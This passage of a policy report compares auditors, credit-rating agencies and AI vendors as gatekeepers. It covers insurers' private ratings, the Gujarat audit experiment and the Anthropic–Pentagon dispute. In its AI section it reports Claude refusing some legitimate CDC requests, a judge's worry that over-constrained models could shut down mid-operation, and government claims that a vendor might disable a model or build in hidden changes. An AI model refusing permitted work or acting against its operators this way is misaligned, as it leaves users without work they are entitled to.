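In KBRA's main reply, three of its staff, Cox, Giacone and Halverstadt (2026), object that the Columbia study counts a one-dollar write-down the same as one of millions, lacks data on which agency rated each bond, and finds its strongest effects among speculative-grade bonds, which make up only about a tenth of the private ratings. They also point out that, by the study's own figures, insurers would need about $4 billion more capital, or 0.5 percent of what they have.

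The Chicago Fed paper, published three months later, addresses part of this by measuring defaults rather than write-downs. It finds inflated ratings among investment-grade bonds but no excess defaults among riskier ones, so the two studies find the problem in different places. The default evidence is also limited, since only 64 privately rated issues in the Chicago data defaulted.

KBRA's point about capital is fair for the industry as a whole, but less reassuring about the insurers that use private ratings most. The Financial Times reports that privately rated assets make up 12 percent of US life insurers' portfolios, compared with 36 percent at Everlake, an insurer owned by the investment firm Blackstone.

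Drexler and Polacek also tested whether insurers wanted private ratings for confidentiality, as some claim, or for lower capital charges. When the NAIC proposed new charges in 2017, insurers that stood to lose more from them increased their use of private ratings more than others did. This is good evidence that capital charges were part of the motive.

Buyers of privately rated bonds do not seem to be misled by the ratings. These bonds paid 126 basis points more than comparable public bonds with the same grade, or an extra $1.26 million a year on $100 million of bonds, though part of that compensates for the difficulty of selling them. Once Drexler and Polacek controlled for yields, private ratings no longer predicted extra defaults. By contrast, the CDO yields that Griffin and Tang studied did not reflect the agencies' generous assumptions. The risk now falls more on people who have bought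 annuities, which pay a retirement income, from insurers that may hold too little capital.

Since January 2026 the NAIC has been able to override a rating that differs from its own analysis by more than three notches. The average gaps in the table are mostly smaller than that, so the override could miss much of the inflation. The NAIC also plans to test the agencies, and hopes to adopt the scheme by the end of 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *NAIC Credit Rating Provider (E) Working Group Moves Toward Adoption* (2026). Agencies' ratings determined the capital treatment of more than 152,000 securities in 2024, too many for NAIC staff to check individually.

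### Ratings of data-centre debt

Insurers are also lending to build data centres for AI. *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* (Lucas, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the NAIC is reviewing the ratings of these projects, most of them private. Some projects have investment-grade ratings before construction is finished. The reviewers are looking at the tenants' credit, the clauses that let tenants leave, and the builders' record of delays and overspending.

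Public ratings have raised doubts too. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI*, a 2026 opinion piece, points to a security backed by a single data centre in Illinois, part of which was getting an AAA rating. One building can support an AAA tranche if the tranche is small enough. For example, a building worth $500 million could lose 60 percent of its value before a $200 million top tranche lost money in a sale. But a data centre without a tenant may be worth far less than the appraisal assumed.

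Pooling several data centres may not reduce risk much if they depend on the same few AI companies. In the earlier example of two loans, the senior tranche became ten times riskier if the loans always defaulted together, as loans on two buildings leased to one tenant probably would. These projects are too new for default records to show whether agencies have accounted for this risk.

Agencies also have to rate the AI companies themselves. GlobalCapital cites a Financial Times report that Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, which are advising Anthropic and OpenAI on their stock market listings, were lobbying for both companies to receive investment-grade ratings. This is evidence of pressure on the agencies, but it doesn't show that they have given in. SpaceX, which owns an AI business and loses money, has received investment-grade ratings from all three big agencies, with Fitch one notch below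 the others. It had $94 billion in cash against $66 billion of liabilities, a cushion that subprime borrowers in 2006 did not have.

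## What happens when someone else pays or chooses

The reforms that followed Enron and the mortgage crisis left companies paying their own auditors and issuers paying their own rating agencies. Other arrangements have been tried a few times. S&P charged investors for its ratings until 1974, and Egan-Jones later built a business on selling ratings to investors. The most informative trial took place outside finance, among factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers changed who chose the auditor, who paid, and who checked the work.

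### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. The plant hires and pays a private firm, which visits three times a year, measures the pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and reports the figures to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. As safeguards, the court barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, limited each team to 15 plants, and let the regulator strike off auditors who file false figures.

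These rules did not produce honest audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were presumably skipping some measurements and making up the figures. The regulator thought the reports were worthless and gave them only a cursory review.

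Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to move 233 plants to a new system for 2009 and 2010. They picked these plants at random from the 473 in two industrial regions that needed such an audit. Each of the 233 was assigned an auditor by lottery and could not replace it. A central fund paid the auditors, who received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of each auditor's readings on unannounced visits, usually within two weeks. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

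The other 240 plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges rechecked a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors. In the table, a reading is "just under the limit" if it falls between 75 and 100 percent of the legal maximum. The last two rows are approximate because they combine several of the study's estimates.

| Reading | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Lottery chose, fund paid |
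|---|---|---|
| Chimney dust just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Chimney dust just under the limit, according to rechecks | 19% | 14% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| All pollutants within the limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |

Under the old system, about 29 of every 100 readings were false passes, in which the auditor reported a figure within the limit although the true one was above it. Under the new system, about 5 were. When auditors made up a figure, they usually chose one just below the limit, which was unlikely to attract the regulator's attention. They even reported too much dust at some clean plants, probably because making up a figure just under the limit cost less than taking a measurement. The new system did not end the practice, since auditors still reported far more readings just under the limit than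 the colleges found.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in 2009 and 15 in 2010. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't come from better firms volunteering for it. Bazerman and his co-authors had argued that auditors tied to a client cannot be impartial even if they try, and had recommended removing the ties instead of punishing the auditors. The Gujarat result fits that recommendation better than the argument behind it, because an auditor who reports a measurement he never took knows he is doing so.

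Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audit visits. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from plant to plant.) Nearly all the improvement was in waste water, where pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower. For organic waste, a fall of that size is about 60 milligrams a litre, against an average of roughly 190 and a legal limit of 30. A plant could therefore cut its pollution a good deal and still break the law, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

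The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, which matches how the regulator punished plants. It threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where the reading was under one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was prepared to act on them. The estimated overall fall also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants that had kept their own auditors. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11.

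Duflo and colleagues estimate the gross cost of the reform at about $1,300 a plant and the benefit of the lower pollution at about $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive.

### Which change did the work

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Testing them separately would have needed many more plants. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the changes would work alone. If a fund pays but the plant chooses, the plant can shop for a lenient auditor. If a lottery chooses but nobody rechecks, the plant can pay the auditor on the side. If colleges recheck but the plant chooses, an auditor known for leniency still wins clients.

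The higher fee alone can't explain why the auditors reported honestly. Doing the work properly cost an auditor an estimated 26,000 rupees more per plant than skipping it, but the new system paid only 21,000 more than the old one. An auditor who cared only about the current fee would have kept the extra money and gone on inventing figures.

When pay for accuracy began in 2010, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations, while reports from the other plants stayed flat. Every auditor in the new system moved to the new pay at the same time, so this part of the evidence is not experimental. Around then, the lottery also reassigned auditors, and each auditor saw how the formula scored its first-year figures. The increase may reflect the money, or auditors learning that their figures were being scored.

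Rechecks seem to have some effect even when they don't change the auditor's pay. Auditors who had recently had an unexpected recheck at one of their old-system plants reported more accurately at such plants afterwards. Duflo and colleagues treat this finding as tentative. They also warn that two years is a short trial, and that over a longer one the colleges doing the rechecks might have begun to collude with the auditors.

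### When S&P began charging issuers

The closest thing to an experiment in credit ratings came in July 1974, when S&P began charging bond issuers for ratings, four years after Moody's did. Jiang and colleagues compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. Because Moody's rated the same bonds throughout, a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change.

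S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which cut the yield by roughly 10 basis points and saved the issuer about $51,000 a year. Ratings rose only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees or bonds whose issuers had weaker credit, and so more to gain from a better rating.

Bonsall, in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014), accepts that the ratings rose but disputes the reason. An issuer that hires an agency will tell it things that the public doesn't know. He found that companies whose issuer-paid ratings were more optimistic than their investor-paid ones went on to earn higher profits. Where the two kinds of rating differed, the gap between dealers' buying and selling prices was also narrower, a sign that traders had learned something. After the switch, issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and quicker at predicting defaults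 than investor-paid ones.

The two explanations are hard to separate, because a large issuer with weak credit is both a valuable client and a company about which private information would help most. New information should lower some ratings as well as raise others, which counts against Bonsall's explanation. But an agency that knows little may grade cautiously, and then learning more would raise its ratings on average. The default record also supports Bonsall's explanation. Both effects may have contributed, and the increase was small. It was a fifth of a category, which is well under one notch even if a category means a whole letter grade, and far less than the gaps that researchers have found in insurers' private ratings.

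Other studies of issuer-paid ratings suggest that agencies' dependence on their clients does affect ratings. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that companies with longer agency relationships had better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often, as they should have if the agencies had learned good reasons to rate them higher. The advantage was greater for companies with more reason to press the agency or to manipulate what they told it, and investors paid less for their bonds. Using data on the fees that Texas towns and other public bodies pay to rating agencies, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2023), in *Rating Agency Fees*, found that issuers who paid more than expected received better ratings, after allowing for credit risk and the complexity of the bond.

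### What an issuer shows only to an agency it hires

Subscriptions can fail to cover the cost of a rating even when it is worth more than that to investors. Suppose a rating costs 100 to produce and each of ten funds would pay 15 for it. If four of them copy the rating instead of paying, the agency collects 90 and loses money, although the rating is worth 150 to the ten funds combined. Bush counts only a handful of agencies that still rely on subscriptions, including Egan-Jones.

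A rating agency paid by subscribers also gets less information. Before 1970, according to Bush, ratings did no better than other measures of credit. An issuer shares private information with an agency it has hired, usually under a confidentiality agreement, but has little reason to share it with any other agency. So the contract that gives an agency its best information also makes it depend on a fee the issuer can withhold.

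Huang and Wang, accounting professors in Hong Kong, tried to measure the value of this access. In 2025 they described a study, covering 1999 to 2018, of 177 accounting frauds at companies that both S&P and Egan-Jones rated. S&P's first negative action, such as a downgrade, came on average 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones's. A statistical model built from public signals, such as share returns and analysts' recommendations, classified companies correctly only 54 percent of the time. Adding S&P's negative actions improved the model's accuracy by 2.5 percent, while adding Egan-Jones's improved it by 1 percent.

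These gains are small, and the model they improve did little better than chance. Companies in financial trouble are more likely to falsify their accounts, so S&P may often have downgraded them for the trouble without noticing the false accounts. An investor would still want the warning three or four months sooner. Egan-Jones points to its early warnings on Enron, WorldCom and Lehman Brothers, but a few famous cases are weak evidence of its average performance.

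Huang and Wang don't conclude that issuers should go on paying. They suggest that regulators could require companies to share some private information, under controlled conditions, with agencies they have not hired. The SEC tried something similar for pooled securities with the data websites, but few agencies have used them because nobody paid for the extra rating.

### What subscribers want

Egan-Jones, which began in 1995, was paid by investors, so economists have used it as a benchmark for the big agencies. Strobl and Xia, whose work Duflo and colleagues cite, compared an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency's ratings of the same companies and found that they differed most where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* found that managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones began to rate their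 companies, since someone outside was now likely to notice the problem anyway. The effect was strongest where issuer-paid ratings tended to be inflated.

An investor's interest in accuracy depends on whether it already owns the bond. Mandel points out that a buyer gains from a harsh first rating, because the bond is then cheaper, but an owner wants the agency to be slow to downgrade. *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* (Bonsall, Gillette and colleagues, 2023) reports that when more of Egan-Jones's clients held a company's bonds, its ratings of that company were more optimistic and less accurate, and its downgrades came later. Some of the pattern could arise in reverse, if clients bought certain bonds because Egan-Jones had rated them generously, but the late downgrades fit what owners want.

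In the working paper *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, Fazeli (2020) found that Egan-Jones, which investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. An institution whose capital requirements depend on ratings can collect the higher yield without holding the extra capital that the risk would normally require. On this view, the rules that give ratings legal force inflate them no matter who pays.

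The broadest comparison finds no general advantage for either payer. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, matched corporate ratings from Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with those of three agencies that issuers pay. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several notches at once, which may be useful to subscribers who trade. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. S&P and Fitch therefore differed from each other as much as either did from Egan-Jones, even though issuers pay both. S&P's size, its access to companies and its fear of another 2008 may matter more than who pays it.

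### Egan-Jones in 2026

Egan-Jones is no longer a pure example of the subscription model. On 7 October 2026 it described itself as a market leader in private placement ratings, which life insurers use to set their capital (Egan-Jones, 2026). In a March statement, it said that "a majority" of its business was for investors, not for companies that want their own securities rated. Issuers therefore pay for some of its work.

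Investors who commission private ratings also differ from the old subscribers, who could ignore a grade they disliked. An insurer needs the grade for its regulator, and by the figures given earlier, a BBB instead of a BB reduces the capital it must hold on a $100 million bond by about $3 million. If that capital costs the insurer 10 percent a year, the better grade is worth $300,000 a year. Sean Egan, the firm's founder, argues that there are fewer conflicts when investors pay. That is plausible for an investor deciding what to buy, but much less so for an insurer that gains from a high grade.

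The March statement was Egan-Jones's reply to the SEC, which had just refused the firm an exemption. SEC rules bar an agency from issuing or maintaining a rating at the request of a client that supplied 10 percent or more of its revenue in the previous financial year. In November 2025 a client asked for an unexpectedly large number of ratings, which would have taken Egan-Jones over the threshold. The SEC could not conclude that an exemption was in the public interest. Egan-Jones replied that the rule falls hardest on small firms and that the SEC had excused others before.

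Both arguments have some merit. A small agency can hardly avoid having large clients, and a rule that stops it from serving them protects the three biggest agencies. But those agencies long defended themselves by saying that a single issuer supplied less than 1 percent of their revenue. A client that supplies a tenth can do far more damage by leaving, whether it is an issuer or an insurer.

In August the SEC refused to recognise Egan-Jones's ratings of government bonds and asset-backed securities. The firm had been registered to rate both until it lost those registrations in a 2013 settlement over claims that it had overstated its experience with such securities. In October 2026 it hired Kenneth Godwin, a former branch chief in the SEC's Office of Credit Ratings, as senior director of ratings (Jarvis, 2026, *Egan-Jones Taps Ex-SEC Examiner To Oversee Ratings*).

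### Senator Franken's proposal

In May 2010 the US Senate voted to take the choice of rating agency away from banks. Al Franken, a Democrat from Minnesota, had proposed that an SEC-supervised board with an investor majority assign an agency to give each new pooled security its first rating. The board could use a lottery or a rotation, or weigh the agencies' records, but it could not ask the bank which agency it preferred. The bank would still pay the fee and could buy further ratings.

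The final Dodd-Frank Act required the SEC to study the idea first. The SEC then had to set up a system that kept banks from choosing their rating agencies, but only as far as it judged one necessary or appropriate in the public interest. In that case it was to use Franken's system unless it found a better one.

Mandel, who defends issuers' fees, makes the fullest case against such a lottery. An agency guaranteed a share of deals has no reason to spend money on good analysts. It might also grade too low, since a rating that starts low rarely needs an embarrassing downgrade. Somebody has to choose which agencies enter the lottery, and the best evidence of quality, the default record, takes a full credit cycle to appear. If the government chooses, the agencies may hesitate to downgrade its debt.

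The objection about effort is right about a pure lottery, which removes both what an agency loses by refusing a client and what it gains by being good. Franken's board was supposed to address this by evaluating the agencies every year and taking their performance into account. Suppose five agencies share 100 deals a year equally and earn 20 on each. If a poor evaluation halved one agency's share, it would lose 200 a year, more than it would save by hiring cheaper analysts if that saved 3 a deal. But the board would need a measure of performance that worked within a year or two, and Mandel is right that defaults would not provide one.

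Mandel's worry about government debt is harder to dismiss, because any public body that hands out business gains some power over the firms that want it. However, the plan covered only pooled securities, and an agency's work on them could be judged separately.

The SEC published its study in December 2012 without endorsing the plan, held a public discussion in May 2013, and adopted no system. Congress's auditors had meanwhile listed seven alternative ways of paying the agencies. Mandel notes that nobody had ever tried several of them. An SEC advisory committee returned to the question in late 2019 and early 2020. Bush, who wants a refined version of the plan, wrote in 2022 that the SEC showed little intention of adopting it.

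Regulators have found milder measures easier to agree on. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the agencies to charge up front for their ratings, according to Duflo and colleagues. This gives agencies less reason to inflate a grade to collect the fee, as Bolton and colleagues' model predicts, but the bank still chooses which agency rates its next deal. European law makes issuers of pooled securities hire two agencies, which Bush favours. CDOs before 2008 give reason to doubt that this helps, because Moody's and S&P both rated most of them and matched each other's generous ratings.

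### Who pays, who chooses and who rechecks

Changing the payer has the weakest record of the three. When S&P changed who paid for its ratings, corporate ratings moved by a fraction of a category, and the investors who paid Egan-Jones had interests of their own. Unlike a subscriber, the Gujarat fund gained nothing from either a clean report or a dirty one.

The case for taking the choice away from the company being judged is stronger, because so many of the failures depended on that company's power to choose. Enron could get Carl Bass removed because Andersen feared losing the account, and banks could take a CDO to another agency. A lottery would remove both threats. But the Gujarat lottery was always combined with rechecks, so nobody knows what it would have achieved alone.

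The most direct evidence, though thin, is for rechecking. It comes from the jump in 2010 and the better figures after surprise visits, and the studies of PCAOB inspections mostly agree. Duflo and colleagues expect rechecks to be weak while clients can still reward leniency, but that depends on the size of the penalty. If an auditor has a 20 percent chance of being rechecked, as in Gujarat, and 1,000 to lose, giving way to a client worth 50 carries an expected loss of 200, provided the recheck finds the lapse and somebody acts on it.

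Rechecking works best when the true answer can be found quickly. The colleges could measure a chimney again within days, but a bond graded AAA may take years to default. Until then, a second analyst can still redo the first one's work. The surveillance department in Griffin and Tang's study reached stricter results than the ratings department, but it could not catch faults in the model that both used.

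Whoever rechecks an audit must also have nothing to gain from the audited company. In Gujarat the colleges were licensed to audit a different class of plant, so none of the plants they visited could offer them future work.

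## Which lessons carry over to AI vendors who refuse their buyers

A court ordered factories in Gujarat to hire pollution auditors, and securities law requires listed companies to hire accounting firms, but no law makes a firm buy an AI model that will refuse some of its requests. A buyer who dislikes one vendor's limits can look for another with looser ones. In 2026 the US military went much further than that against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

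### Three trades compared

The table sets AI vendors beside auditors and rating agencies on seven conditions that affect whether a promise to refuse holds.

| Condition | Auditor | Rating agency | AI vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from a refusal | Investors, and through them honest companies | Bond buyers, and through them sound issuers | Mostly strangers to the deal |
| Who can see it | Everyone, if the auditor qualifies its opinion, but not if the client backs down first | Everyone, unless the issuer hides the grade | The user who made the request, and sometimes the vendor |
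| Does the law make buyers hire a refuser? | Yes, for listed companies | In effect, where rules still rely on ratings | No |
| Weight of one client | Small for the firm, large for one office or partner | Usually under 1 percent of revenue for the big agencies | Up to 12 percent at Anthropic in 2025 |
| Ease of switching | Slow, and public for listed companies | Easy for a new security before 2008 | Easy for one request, hard for a whole system |
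| Side business | Consulting, now mostly banned for audited companies | Other ratings for the same bank | The work itself is the main business |
| Liability for giving in | Investors can sue | Limited, though two agencies paid large settlements | Mostly untested |

Anthropic published its finances in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, so its dependence on individual customers is easier to judge than most vendors'. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports that its two largest customers each supplied 12 percent of its revenue in 2025. SEC rules would stop a rating agency from rating securities at the request of customers that large. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that no customer supplied more than 10 percent in the first nine months of 2026, though the top five together still supplied about a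 quarter.

Anthropic also sells through companies that have other kinds of influence over it. Alba, Torrence and Day (2026) explain in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue* that Google, Amazon and Microsoft resell Claude to their cloud customers and are also Anthropic's investors, suppliers and competitors. European regulators fined Fitch for rating organisations that had one of its indirect shareholders on their boards. No comparable rule stops an AI vendor's investors from being its main sales channel.

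The evidence on how easily customers can switch AI vendors seems contradictory. Muppidi and Hirsch's *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* reports that many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and can cut their spending at any time. But PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a note for investors, argues that Claude's coding tool is too deeply embedded in companies' systems for a rival model to replace it. In a poll of 500 US executives cited by ITPro, 47 percent said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI vendor shut off service.

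However, a buyer can get around a refusal without switching vendors. It can keep using Claude for most work and send the refused request to another model, whereas a company can't send one awkward page of its accounts to a different auditor. Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year with a vendor that refuses 1 percent of the work. If the firm takes only that work elsewhere, the vendor loses about $10,000 a year. Refusing then costs the vendor little, but it also prevents little unless the other vendors refuse too, a weakness that banks exploited when they shopped for ratings.

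The ban on auditors selling consulting to the companies they audit has no close equivalent for AI, because a vendor cannot separate refusing requests from selling its model. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by use, so it earns almost nothing from a request it refuses, as rating agencies before 2008 earned almost nothing from a deal they refused.

If courts made vendors pay for harm that buyers did with their models, vendors would have a reason to refuse even when nobody thanked them for it. Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic warns investors about product liability. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit unfair.

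### When a buyer gains from being refused

A sound company pays for an audit that might go against it because investors will then pay more for its shares. A buyer of AI benefits from a vendor's refusals in the same way only if outsiders know about the refusals, trust the buyer more because of them, and have something the buyer wants.

A mortgage lender could meet those conditions. Suppose it uses an AI model to prepare loan files and then sells the loans to investors. When an employee asks the model to fill in a plausible income for an applicant who has not documented one, the model refuses. If the lender can prove that every file went through this model, investors have less reason to fear invented incomes. If they accept a yield 0.1 percentage points lower on $500 million of loans, the lender saves $500,000 a year. It would gain nothing if it could secretly send files with undocumented incomes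 to another model that would invent the figures.

A debt collector probably could not benefit from a vendor's refusals. Suppose it wants letters that falsely threaten people with arrest, and the vendor's model won't write them. The people who owe the money would be glad, but they didn't choose the collector and can't switch to another. The lenders who hire the collector care mainly about how much it recovers. The refusal costs the collector money and earns it no trust it can use, so it will look for another vendor. If courts fined collectors for false threats, the refusal would save the collector money instead.

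A military buyer is closer to the debt collector. Some citizens might trust an army more if its AI vendor had ruled out helping it spy on them, but the army's budget comes from the legislature and doesn't depend on that trust.

### Two limits and a demand for all lawful uses

The fullest record of the Pentagon dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security work, since March 2025. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

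The terms for this work were looser than those for ordinary customers. For example, they allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person directing them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI made forms of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

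On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The order was the reverse of a compulsory audit because it required the department to hire only vendors that would not refuse a lawful request.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. He said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. If Anthropic refused, he threatened to either name it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it.

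Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Formal notices followed on 4 March under two laws on supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the "supply chain risk" label had normally been reserved for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

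### The government's argument

The strongest objection to Anthropic's position is that the company is unelected. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to fight wars, and that a vendor able to withhold or change a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. The America First Policy Institute, which published it, was the only group to file a brief for the government in the Washington case.

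The comparison with auditors supports part of this. An auditor refuses under accounting rules that it did not write, and a public board inspects how it applies them. Anthropic wrote its own limits on weapons and surveillance. It defended the weapons limit mainly by pointing to what Claude can do reliably, which Anthropic is well placed to know, much as an auditor knows whether the evidence supports an account. The surveillance limit rests partly on Anthropic's view that the law is out of date, and Congress has a better claim than a vendor to judge that.

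The government also had some evidence that refusals can obstruct legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its requests. Similar refusals during a military operation could lead to deaths. But the Pentagon used Claude Gov, and tests each new model with its cloud providers before deploying it. Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with Anthropic's fix.

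The claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation had weaker factual support. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, had written that the company could disable or alter Claude during a war. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might instead build hidden changes into a future version.

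Michael also said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to one limit if the Pentagon called to ask permission. He treated this as a demand for a say in operations. An exception that depends on a phone call is hard to use in combat, so a fixed limit that officers can plan around might suit an army better.

### Two courts, two laws

Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that the designation did not fit the law behind it, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. The evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, in which he wrote that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

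On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judges Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, and Neomi Rao were in the majority, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and make military operations fail.

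The majority did not claim that Anthropic had bad motives. *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case and held that the question under this law was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The law covers anyone who might "otherwise manipulate" a system, which the majority took to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

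If that reading stands, it could affect many companies besides Anthropic, since every large AI vendor trains its models to decline some requests. In its petition for a rehearing on 13 October, Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary almost unchecked power over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The majority reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology is the secretary's job and that judges are poorly placed to do it.

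The government asked the full court on 18 November to reject the petition (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

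### What the Pentagon's other vendors agreed to

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses records that The Intercept sued to obtain to describe a close relationship between the military and four AI companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI). The Pentagon could therefore turn to another vendor, as a bank with a doubtful CDO could turn to another rating agency in 2006.

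OpenAI said in July 2026 that its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. The first two sound very similar to the limits for which the Pentagon punished Anthropic.

One explanation is that OpenAI's clauses are weaker. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's deal were "safety theater", but he runs a competitor. It is also unclear from OpenAI's summary who decides whether a particular use breaks a limit. If officials decide, the clauses may add little to what the law already forbids.

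Lin's findings suggest another explanation, that the government was angry about the public quarrel. She thought officials would plausibly have made a quiet deal with Anthropic once they had punished it in public. Both explanations may be partly right. Michael was still objecting to the terms themselves on 20 November, when he told CNBC that Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for managing battles or developing weapons. Those restrictions are broader than the two limits in the court record, and he may have had the stricter commercial terms in mind.

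A private refusal, of the kind auditors usually make, would have given outsiders no reason to trust Anthropic more. By announcing its refusal, Anthropic let other customers and its own staff see it, and made it very hard to back down later. But a public refusal embarrasses the buyer, and this buyer had unusual ways to retaliate.

### A client that can take away more than its fees

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, or about 2.2 percent of its 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion. Revenue then grew to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, and six months of the agreement would have supplied at most about 0.3 percent of that. Enron paid about half of 1 percent of Andersen's fees. Neither client's fees alone mattered much to the whole firm.

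An ordinary client can take away only its own business. Enron could have dismissed Andersen but could not have ordered other companies to do the same. The Pentagon could threaten companies that sold to it, and Hegseth's announcement covered even work unrelated to the military. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

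Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". It had an incentive to make the harm look large in court. But even $2 billion would have been 20 times the most the agreement could pay in a year, and more than two-fifths of Anthropic's 2025 sales.

A customer's power to punish refusal changes the calculation for any vendor. In the earlier example, a gatekeeper refuses a client worth 50 because giving in has an expected cost of 100. Suppose the client can also destroy other business worth 1,000, and the gatekeeper sees a 10 percent chance that it will do so if refused. Refusing then has an expected cost of 150, more than the 100 for giving in, so a gatekeeper that cares only about money gives in.

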